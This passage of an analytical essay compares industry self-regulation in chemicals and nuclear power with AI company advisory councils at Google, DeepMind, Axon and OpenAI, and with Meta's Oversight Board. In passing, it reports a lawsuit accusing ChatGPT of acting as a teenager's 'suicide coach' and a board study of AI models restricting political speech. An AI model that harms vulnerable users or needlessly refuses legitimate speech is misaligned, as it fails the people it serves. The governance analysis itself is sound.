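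Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified what companies had to set up but not what results they had to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably have complied by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so, and one of its directors described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another.

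*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether a programme like this could work. Sociologists had suggested it might, because executives would shame laggards in meetings, absorb new values and pick up good ideas from one another. Economists expected companies to join for the reputation without making the effort.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American law requires plants to report. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

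Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than similar companies outside it and, relative to their branch of the industry, improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction, and the programme looks bad only in comparison with non-members.

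As with Fairtrade coffee, the selection effect could make Responsible Care look worse than it was. If companies with hard-to-fix pollution problems joined to get help or deflect criticism, they might have improved slowly even in an excellent programme.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias in a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that would push a company to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose Dow Chemical has a plant in New Jersey that faces local pressure to clean up. That pressure may make joining more attractive to Dow, and if Dow joins, its Louisiana plant automatically joins too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Membership that results from such outside pressure is less likely to reflect the Louisiana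 plant's own problems. Another factor they used was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so this equals losing almost four years of progress. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads easily between a company's plants, since New Jersey's problems would then affect Louisiana's pollution after all. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and a different main measure, air pollution per employee, and found no statistically significant average effect, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. There is therefore fairly strong evidence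 that Responsible Care did not reduce emissions, but weaker evidence that it increased them.

King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme could increase pollution because membership worked as a "smoke screen". It made companies look alike to outsiders, and after an accident a member could point to the programme as proof that it had followed accepted practice. If membership protected a company from criticism, the company had less reason to spend money on cleaning up. The public might therefore be safer with no safety body than with a weak one.

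### What outside certification changed

The trade association eventually accepted much of the criticism. It announced a new system in 2002, launched mandatory outside certification in 2005 and required every member to complete its audits by the end of 2007. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

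Later studies don't confirm this. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared how emissions changed at members' plants and at other chemical plants once certification became mandatory. It found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on their likelihood or severity. Vidovic and Khanna worked on both studies, so the results are not fully independent. Serious accidents are also rare, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect.

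Outside checks cut false reporting sharply in Gujarat but achieved little under Responsible Care, most likely because the auditors were checking different things. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution and sent the figures to an agency that could shut the plant down. Responsible Care's auditors certified that a company had a management system, modelled on ISO 14001, for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not certify any particular level of emissions. A company could therefore pass honestly and pollute as before, which is decoupling between means and ends.

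The law may also have come to require most of what the auditors were looking for, which would have left certification little to add. In an earlier draft of their paper, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

King and Lenox blamed the programme's poor results on the lack of sanctions. They may be right, but Responsible Care also lacked outside checks and numerical targets in the period they studied, so their study can't show that the lack of sanctions was the cause. The reform added only outside checks and made no measurable difference, which gives their explanation some support but is equally consistent with a lack of targets being the cause.

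### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the electricity companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They pay for it and every operator belongs to it, so it is as much an industry body as Responsible Care. The title of the best-known study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the companies' position. Another accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each had a strong interest in how the worst-run companies operated their plants.

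INPO sends teams to inspect each plant every year or two. The teams include experienced staff on loan from other operators, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to fool. Each team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, and gives the plant an overall rating.

The ratings get much of their force from an annual meeting where INPO shows the companies' chief executives how their plants compare. A poor rating embarrasses an executive in front of the people whose opinion he probably values most. Responsible Care also relied on embarrassment, but its companies graded themselves, whereas INPO's ratings come from people who have inspected the plant in person. A poor rating also costs money, because the operators' mutual insurance company considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

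Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that INPO could make an adverse decision against a company that helped fund it, but in this case it did so only after the federal regulator had closed the plant. INPO criticised the plant's management in private for years without much result. In 1987 the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The owner drew up a plan for reopening. INPO told the company's board of directors that the plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

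### The gorilla in the closet

King and Lenox report that Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could not close a reactor, but it could report what it found to the NRC, which could. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had done so only twice in about twenty years. The NRC carried out its own inspection both times and ordered a shutdown in one case. The threat may have worked well enough that INPO rarely had to use it, or INPO may have been reluctant to report its own members.

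The main objection to treating INPO as a success for self-regulation is that nobody can separate its effect from the regulator's. The NRC tightened its own rules and inspections after the same accident. All the operators also joined INPO at about the same time, so there were no similar plants outside it for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this point about self-regulation in concentrated industries generally, and it is one reason they chose to study chemicals. The case for INPO therefore rests on interviews, documents and the judgement of people who watched it work, which is real evidence but of a different kind from the results in Gujarat.

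Despite this objection, INPO may still have been useful. The NRC already existed in 1979 and had not prevented Three Mile Island, so a regulator alone was evidently not enough. The chemical industry also had a federal regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency, and Responsible Care still failed to reduce its members' emissions. A regulator may help a private body only if that body inspects its members and is willing to pass on what it finds. King and Lenox similarly hypothesize that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". They add that INPO had the advantages of fewer companies to supervise and government regulation that limited economic competition between them. A company that spent more on safety therefore had less reason to fear losing customers to a cheaper rival. AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely.

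INPO keeps its reports and ratings confidential. Its defenders argue that this improves the inspections, because staff will admit mistakes to visiting colleagues that they would hide from a newspaper or a court. They may well be right, but people living near Peach Bottom could not find out that INPO had been worried about the plant for years. Because INPO does not publish its concerns, neighbours cannot treat a lack of public criticism from it as evidence that a plant is safe.

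The neighbours can accept INPO's confidentiality more easily because they don't have to rely on INPO. The NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its findings. If an AI company said its safety board had to work in confidence, as INPO does, the public would have good reason to ask who else inspects the company and publishes the results. Even without seeing the board's reports, an outsider could also ask whether the board has ever taken a finding to a regulator, and whether an insurer charges the company more when the board is dissatisfied.

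## Advisory councils at Google, Axon and OpenAI

INPO could only criticise a badly run reactor, but a federal regulator paid attention to its criticism and could close the reactor. Many AI companies' safety boards have had no power of their own and no regulator to act on their criticism. Google, its London laboratory DeepMind, the police-equipment maker Axon and OpenAI each recruited outside experts who could only advise the company. The councils at Google, DeepMind and Axon lasted between nine days and about four years. OpenAI started its council in October 2025.

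### Nine days at Google

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the US military. Google dropped the contract and published a set of AI principles. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to review its projects and report on whether any broke those principles. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an "AI council" to head off controversy* (2019), the council would have no set agenda and no veto, but Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, said its reports "will help keep us honest".

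The members included a philosopher, an economist and several computer scientists. Critics objected to the inclusion of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, withdrew within days, saying this was not the right forum for him. More than 2,400 employees signed a petition to remove James over past remarks that they called anti-trans and anti-immigrant, the Press Herald reported. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, which had not yet met.

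The council never reviewed a project, so nobody can say whether Google would have taken its advice. But its end shows how little protection it had. Google had picked every member, so each choice looked like a statement of the company's own values, and Google could drop all eight as soon as they became an embarrassment. The members also didn't represent any particular group. In the FSC, conservation groups and timber companies don't have to approve of one another, because each side has its own votes.

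Google employees had far more influence than the council. Within about a year, they helped end a Pentagon contract and the council itself, though they had no formal role in either decision.

Joanna Bryson, the member who doubted that Google wanted the council for display, suggested that concern about liability was another motive. She said companies want to be able to show that they tried their best before releasing a product. This is a respectable reason to seek advice and might make a company listen, but a company could also ignore the council and still cite it in its defence.

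### A panel with a budget

DeepMind had already tried a stronger arrangement. In 2015 its health division began working with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, on Streams, an app that alerts clinicians when a patient may have acute kidney injury. In 2016 journalists revealed that the hospitals had given DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. That year DeepMind Health also appointed a panel of public figures as Independent Reviewers. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel, and its members included Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet.

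The reviewers had a budget to hire their own specialists, and they published an annual report. For the first report, in July 2017, they paid a law firm to examine the data agreements and a security firm to test DeepMind's systems. The security firm found no serious weaknesses, but the reviewers criticised the original agreement with the Royal Free as unclear and said the company had been slow to involve patients and the public. That same week, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by how it shared the records. The reviewers could add detail and advice, but journalists had exposed the problem, and only the regulator could declare it unlawful.

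In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers asked harder questions about DeepMind itself. They wanted the company to explain how it meant to make money from health care and how independent it was of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and they warned it against acquiring monopoly power over hospitals. Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google and that the panel would close. It said the panel had been designed for a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one.

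The timing is consistent with the company closing the panel to remove its critics. But Google was gathering its health projects into one division at the time, and might well have closed the panel even if its reports had been full of praise. Either way, patients lost their reviewers just as the relationship with Google, which the reviewers had asked about, was changing.

This council was probably the best equipped of the four to inform outsiders. It could pay for its own evidence, and anyone could read its criticism and check what DeepMind did about it, although DeepMind could still close the council.

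### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon makes Taser stun weapons and many of the body cameras that American police wear. In 2018 it set up an AI Ethics Board of outside lawyers, computer scientists, civil-liberties advocates and people with policing experience. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was too unreliable and worked less well for some groups of people, and Axon agreed not to sell it.

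The commitment was real, since police departments might have bought the product, but it was fairly easy to make when face recognition was unpopular and Axon had none ready to sell.

The board faced a harder test over a drone carrying a Taser. Axon asked it about a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop remotely operated Taser drones for use in schools. This plan was much broader than the police pilot, and the board had never reviewed it. Some members heard about it shortly before the announcement and urged the company to hold back.

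The board objected publicly the same day. Axon paused the project on 5 June, and by the next day nine of the board's 11 or 12 members (accounts differ) had resigned, including Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of those who resigned had not opposed it. The resignations were therefore at least partly about Axon bypassing the board's vote against the pilot, not just about drones.

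There is a fairly good case that outside pressure changed Axon's plans, because the company reversed itself within three days of a public announcement. It is less clear how much of that pressure came from the board, since many others were also attacking the idea. The private vote did not stop Axon, so if the board had any effect, it came from objecting in public and leaving.

Later in 2022 Axon formed an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which is also only advisory. Axon kept following the old board's advice against face recognition for about three years after that board ended. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had led the old board, worried that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside vetting. Axon could reasonably say that the technology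 had improved since 2019, but it had no obligation to show this to the people who had advised against using it.

### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI announced its council on 14 October 2025, when it already faced a lawsuit accusing ChatGPT of becoming a teenager's "suicide coach". The eight members were researchers and clinicians, several of whom specialised in children and technology. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* (Belanger, 2025) pointed out that none was an expert in suicide prevention. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members' role is to "advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy ways of interacting with AI, while OpenAI remains "responsible for the decisions we make."

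OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the power to halt releases, but offered the well-being council only regular check-ins and recurring meetings. In the announcement, OpenAI did not give members the right to publish their advice or promise to respond to it.

The council has probably influenced some details. OpenAI says that before the council formally existed, it consulted individual members on which parental controls to build first and how to word a message telling parents that their child may be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also credits council experts with helping on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These are the company's own accounts, but there's no strong reason to doubt them. A company can take this kind of advice without giving up a product it wants to sell.

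Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, a feature known as "adult mode". Altman had not warned staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, so the council had probably not discussed the announcement. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025).

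| Date | What happened to adult mode |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman announces it, with a launch planned for December |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI moves the launch to the first quarter of 2026 and says it wants better age prediction first |
| January 2026 | The council objects |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the launch again, without a new date |
| 25 March 2026 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has shelved the feature indefinitely |
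| September 2026 | Still no launch date, but OpenAI has not cancelled the idea |

The public knows about the January meeting through the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the members unanimously opposed the plan. They thought that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the erotica. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the members that it intended to go ahead.

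The Decoder describes a unanimous vote, but Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a unanimous warning, so the council may not have held a formal vote. Engadget counts eight members, but one of the original eight, the psychologist Andrew Przybylski, may have left by then. His profile in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Capturing the Digital Footprints of Video Game Play* mentions advising the council "in 2025" and gives no reason for any departure.

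By June 2026 OpenAI listed only six council members. The other person missing from the list was Sara Johansen, who by August was OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). The council lost an outsider, though Johansen may well have more influence inside the company. An adviser who hopes for a job at the company also has a reason to go easy on it.

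### The 12% error

Data supported the council's warning about minors. According to the Journal, OpenAI's age-prediction system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI replied that the system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

Both the worry and the reply make sense, because the error is large as a number of minors but small as a share of the users treated as adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would let through 12 million of them. OpenAI put its total weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. If the system had correctly passed all of the roughly 800 million adults, minors would have made up 12 million of the 812 million people it treated as adults, or about 1.5%. An engineer might be pleased with that percentage, while a child psychologist would think about the 12 million minors,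 although not all of them would have looked for erotica.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a figure of about 10% but describes it as the share of all users the system could misclassify. That is a different measure because it would include adults wrongly treated as children.

OpenAI kept working on age prediction and found another use for it. Since August 2026, the company has automatically moved users it estimates to be under 18 to a more protected version of ChatGPT, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). ChatGPT still refused requests for explicit sexual material in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

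### Did the objection cause the delay?

The council objected in January, and by the end of March OpenAI had shelved the feature. This isn't clear evidence of the council's influence, because OpenAI had already postponed the feature in December, before the meeting. It wanted to improve its age prediction, as Peters (2025) reported that month in *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026*.

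OpenAI's explanation in March didn't mention the council either. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users", such as making the model more intelligent, and still believed in "treating adults like adults". Companies don't always give their real reasons, and few would volunteer that their own advisers had called a product dangerous.

The Financial Times, as summarised by The Next Web, found several other pressures. Engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content, and when they used data that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some employees asked what erotica had to do with OpenAI's mission. Investors wondered why the company would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*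 reports that investors' criticism and internal resistance were decisive.

OpenAI was also retreating from consumer products generally. Within days it closed its video app, Sora, and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). Nobody has reported that the council asked for either change. If OpenAI was dropping products that its advisers had not opposed, it might have dropped this one without their opposition too.

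The best evidence that the council's advice had an effect is OpenAI's statement to the Financial Times that it would conduct long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and "emotional attachments" before deciding on the product. That is very close to the council's main worry in January. The advice may have influenced this plan, but OpenAI's staff and the families suing the company had raised similar concerns.

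Bayes' rule shows how much the other pressures matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outsider initially sees a 0.30 probability that the council has real influence over releases. If it does, the probability that OpenAI shelves a product after the council objects is 0.90. If it doesn't, that probability depends on the other pressures on OpenAI.

| Other reasons to shelve the product | Chance of shelving without influence | Belief that the council has influence |
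|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.10 | 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79 |
| Many | 0.60 | 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39 |

The adult mode case belongs in the second row. The delay should make an outsider only slightly more confident in the council, and the report that OpenAI had told members it would go ahead anyway should cancel some or all of that added confidence.

The council may also have had an indirect effect. Someone told the Journal about the meeting, and news outlets around the world repeated the phrase "sexy suicide coach" shortly before the Financial Times reported that the company had given up. The coverage might have led an investor who had ignored the issue to start asking questions. But any such effect depended on a leak, and outsiders can't count on another one.

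OpenAI could make such cases easier to judge by publishing the council's advice on a product, with the date and the company's reply. Outsiders could then see whether the plans changed and whether the company's reasons matched the council's. OpenAI could still leave out confidential details and keep full authority over the decision. DeepMind's reviewers did about half of this by publishing their own reports.

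### Are the councils worth having?

Advisory councils give companies access to knowledge they may lack. OpenAI's members did not need a veto to identify the two main problems with adult mode. Axon's board raised the dangers of face recognition on body cameras years before a police force tried it. A company that wants to avoid mistakes can get such early warnings at very little cost.

Outside advisers are also freer to speak than employees, because a professor at Harvard or Georgia Tech who annoys OpenAI keeps their university job. TechRadar reported that Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, lost that job early in 2026, soon after raising concerns about adult mode. OpenAI says the departure had nothing to do with those concerns and followed an allegation of discrimination, which Beiermeister calls "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the departure may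 still make other employees less willing to raise concerns.

That freedom is useful to the public only if the advisers use it. OpenAI's council did not publish its objection, and the members who made it remain anonymous. They may have been bound by confidentiality or thought they could achieve more in private.

All four companies presented their councils to the public as a sign of responsibility. Whether this was legitimacy laundering depends on how much the councils changed what the companies did, which varies by the kind of decision. OpenAI seems to take advice on how to word a warning to parents, and Axon took advice on a product it wasn't yet selling. But both companies went ahead, or planned to, against their advisers' wishes on products their leaders personally wanted, Axon's Taser drone and OpenAI's adult mode. This looks like decoupling that sets in only when following the advice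 would mean giving up something the company wants. It's less cynical than having a council purely for show, but a customer relying on the council to stop a dangerous product is hardly better off.

### What a resignation tells outsiders

The strongest thing an adviser can do is resign and say why. Doing so means losing access to the company, any fee, and the chance to influence later decisions, so advisers tend not to do it over minor issues.

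A rough model shows what outsiders can learn from it. An adviser who stays has a probability *q* of persuading the company on the next important question, which would do an amount of good *V*. Leaving in public does an amount of good *A* by warning others but has a personal cost *k*. The adviser should resign if

*A* − *k* > *qV*.

Suppose *V* is 10, *A* is 3 and *k* is 1. The adviser resigns only if *q* is below 0.2, so outsiders can infer from a resignation that someone who has watched the company closely sees less than a one in five chance of persuading it. They learn much less when the adviser stays, because the adviser may think the company listens, value the position highly, or expect a resignation to go unnoticed.

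A resignation is most informative when several people leave together and give the same reason. The public learned a great deal when nine members left Axon's board over a specific product, weeks after voting on a milder version of it. Acquisti's withdrawal from Google's council was informative about the council but not about any Google product. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from Przybylski's departure from OpenAI's council, which had no public explanation. The same is true of many staff departures. For example, the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reports that Chloé Bakalar left without any public announcement.

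A company is unlikely to fake a mass resignation, because it would lose the benefit of having eminent advisers. The threat of one may also restrain the company beforehand. But the threat works only if the company still cares about losing those advisers, and each adviser can resign only once, whereas a body with an approval right can refuse one product after another. The advisers who left Axon in June 2022 could then criticise the company only from outside, as Friedman did over face recognition, while Axon chose their successors.

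Resignations are therefore mixed evidence about a safety board. They suggest that the members were independent, but also that their independence was not enough to make the company listen. Customers learn of a resignation after the board has failed, and the members who stay are those who objected least.

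## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board whose rulings it has to follow. Since 2020 the board has decided whether Meta was right to remove disputed posts or leave them up. It has no say over the release of AI models, but it has published more than 200 rulings, so outsiders can count how often it has ruled against Meta, which they can hardly do for the advisory councils.

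### Who pays, and who can remove whom

Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into a trust to fund the board for six years, according to Lawfare. The trust is a separate legal entity, and Meta can't take back money it has paid in. The trust owns the company that hires the staff and pays the members, whose pay can't depend on how they rule. But when the money runs low, the trustees have to ask Meta for more, and Meta decides how much to give.

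Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other original members. Under the board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), members now select their successors, and the trustees formally appoint them. A member can serve up to three terms of three years. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a ruling that Meta dislikes. Meta picks the trustees, so it keeps some indirect influence over who sits on the board.

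Meta can't remove these protections alone. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the board's members and a majority of the individual trustees. Under the June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta also needs the consent of two-thirds of the members to amend its own commitments in a way that withdraws an authority it has granted. Google's council had no such protection against changes by the company.

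The board's ruling on a post is binding unless carrying it out would break the law, and Meta has seven days to act. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may refuse but must respond to publicly within 60 days. The board chooses which appeals to hear, but it can't review WhatsApp or private messages, and Meta can withhold information that it considers unnecessary for a case. The board has only the powers listed in its charter, so it can't order Meta to change how it ranks posts or to hold back an AI product.

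### A deepfake of a British politician

In September 2026 the board ruled on an AI-generated Facebook video that faked a British local politician's views on immigration. Meta had left the video up. The board found that it contained hate speech against refugees and that Meta should remove it (*AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*).

Anyone who wants such a video removed must first report it to Meta and exhaust Meta's appeals. They then have 15 days to appeal to the board. A committee of members has up to 90 days to select the case, and a panel of five, with at least one member from the region, aims to rule within 90 days after the case is announced. If a majority of the whole board rejects the draft, a new panel takes over. Meta then has seven days to act on the ruling. The whole process can take more than six months, and a faked video can do most of its damage in a weekend.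 The board has a 30-day procedure for urgent cases, but can use it only if Meta asks or consents.

The ruling came out on 17 September, so Meta had until the 24th to remove the video. It also had to look for identical copies posted in a similar context and remove them if it judged that it had the technical and operational capacity to do so. A slightly different fake, or a similar fake of another politician, would need a new decision from Meta and perhaps another appeal.

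The board issued a second deepfake decision the same day, and the two concerned the harassment of refugees and women, according to MediaPost's *Oversight Board* (2026). It tried to address the wider problem through recommendations, including that Meta prioritize AI content that users report, according to Bell's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (2026). Meta had until 16 November to respond and was free to reject the recommendations.

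According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Meta followed some of the board's earlier advice about AI and started labelling AI-created and altered content. Labelling reaches far more people than removing any one video, although it came from the board's power to make recommendations, the weaker of its two powers.

### Who decides that a recommendation is complete

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the board's members, reports that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. It says that, by the board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

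According to the annual report for 2024, 74% of 317 recommendations since 2021 were "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". The figure includes recommendations that may have been sensible but, by Meta's own account, didn't require it to do anything new. It also includes work in progress, which may never be finished.

By its own count, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). An appendix gives the status of 89 entries Meta was tracking in the second half of that year, some of which combine several similar recommendations.

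| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

Meta decides which column an entry belongs in. The board often sets a test for whether a recommendation has been carried out, but Meta sometimes marks the work complete without meeting it. For example, Meta had replaced CrowdTangle with a new Content Library. Researchers and journalists had used CrowdTangle to follow what was spreading on Meta's platforms, and the board asked Meta to make the replacement at least as good. The board would count this as done when at least 75% of users in a representative survey believed they could reasonably continue their research.

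In its update, Meta described its contacts with users and a public list of changes to the tool, but reported no survey. It marked the recommendation complete and said it would provide no further updates. Meta described its commitment as "implementing in part", so a careful reader of the appendix could tell that something was missing, but someone who saw only a total of completed recommendations could not.

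### Why a high overturn rate proves little

The board overturns Meta's decisions more often than it upholds them. This is weak evidence of how often Meta gets things wrong, because the board picks the cases it thinks are most likely to guide future decisions, and people tend to appeal only when they think Meta has made a mistake.

The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* also lists "summary" decisions, which cover posts where Meta reversed its original decision after the board had selected the case. Suppose, using invented figures, that the board publishes 30 summary decisions and 30 full decisions in a year, and that 18 of the full decisions overturn Meta. If the board counts every summary decision as overturning Meta, its overturn rate is 80%, but it has overruled Meta only 18 times when the company was still defending its decision. The summary decisions have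 some value, since the board's interest probably prompted Meta to look again, but they don't show that the board can make Meta do something it doesn't want to do.

The full cases don't show much of this either. Meta gives up almost nothing by restoring or deleting a post, whether or not it intends to take the board's advice on policy. By Spence's reasoning, many overturned decisions about single posts are therefore a weaker separating signal than one refusal that delays a valuable product.

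The board's caseload is small, too. Appeals Centre Europe (2025), which settles disputes between users and social media platforms under European law, made more than 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025, after less than a year of work. That is roughly seven times as many as the Oversight Board has issued since it began. Over three-quarters of the Centre's decisions went against the platform. The comparison is a little unfair, because the European decisions don't bind the platforms and the Oversight Board is trying to set precedents rather than work through a backlog. But precedents help other users only if Meta applies them to other posts.

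### The policy change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which users write. It also dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on referring to women as "household objects or property", according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Its automated systems would stop looking for less severe violations and focus on content such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the old approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company published no error rates.

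There is no public sign that Meta asked the board for an opinion first. Meta can request a policy advisory opinion at any time, but the charter did not require it to.

The board responded in April with rulings and 17 recommendations related to the overhaul. It said Meta had decided on fact-checking "hastily" and should study the new system's effectiveness more closely, according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*. One recommendation asked Meta to keep comparing the notes with fact-checking on speed, accuracy and volume where false information could endanger the public. At the end of 2025, Meta listed its commitment to this as "assessing feasibility".

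By then Meta had requested an advisory opinion on expanding Community Notes beyond the United States, and the board accepted the request on 19 November. Meta asked which factors it should consider, not whether it should have dropped the fact-checkers. The board warned of human rights risks in March 2026, and by October it was commenting on Meta's tests of the notes in 16 Latin American countries.

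Meta broke none of the board's rules in any of this. The board judges posts mainly against Meta's policies and values, so Meta can change the correct decision in thousands of future cases by rewriting a policy. Board members can still cite human rights norms, but they can't restore the old policy. In the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), by contrast, conservation groups and unions vote on the standard itself.

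Meta's changes were partly in line with what the board had wanted. The board's charter tells members to pay particular attention to the harm of removing speech. In Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2025) singled out the board's effect on work to "reduce over-enforcement while protecting free expression". This praise may well be accurate, but it was also convenient for Meta that year.

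### Less money and wider ambitions

In 2024 Meta promised its Oversight Board at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites sources who said that by April 2026 Meta had cut the board's funding significantly and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. Meta had also told members that it might stop funding the board after 2028, and it was referring fewer cases and policy questions to them.

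In May, Meta added $13 million to the trust. Board co-chair Carozza said in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that this would secure the board's operations through 2028. At the rate promised in 2024, $13 million would last about five months.

The trust prevents Meta from taking money back, but it can't make Meta put more in. The board started with six years of funding and has about two left at the end of 2026. As 2028 approaches, its members will be ruling on Meta while Meta decides whether to keep funding the board. Platformer attributes the cuts to budget pressure and changing priorities, so they aren't clear evidence that Meta is punishing the board for its decisions.

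So far the members don't seem to have become more timid. In June 2026 they raised "serious questions" about due process when Meta bans accounts, a subject they had only recently begun to review, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump. Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal of content linked to the movement, while critics suspected suppression, according to Combs's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026).

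The board is also trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. In July it published a report on whether leading AI models restrict political speech, which *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes as part of this effort. In October it published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). It has no authority over any of these companies. One option under discussion in the spring was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other technology platforms. Members who recommend their model of oversight to AI developers may therefore also be looking for their next source of income, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

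### Should AI companies copy it?

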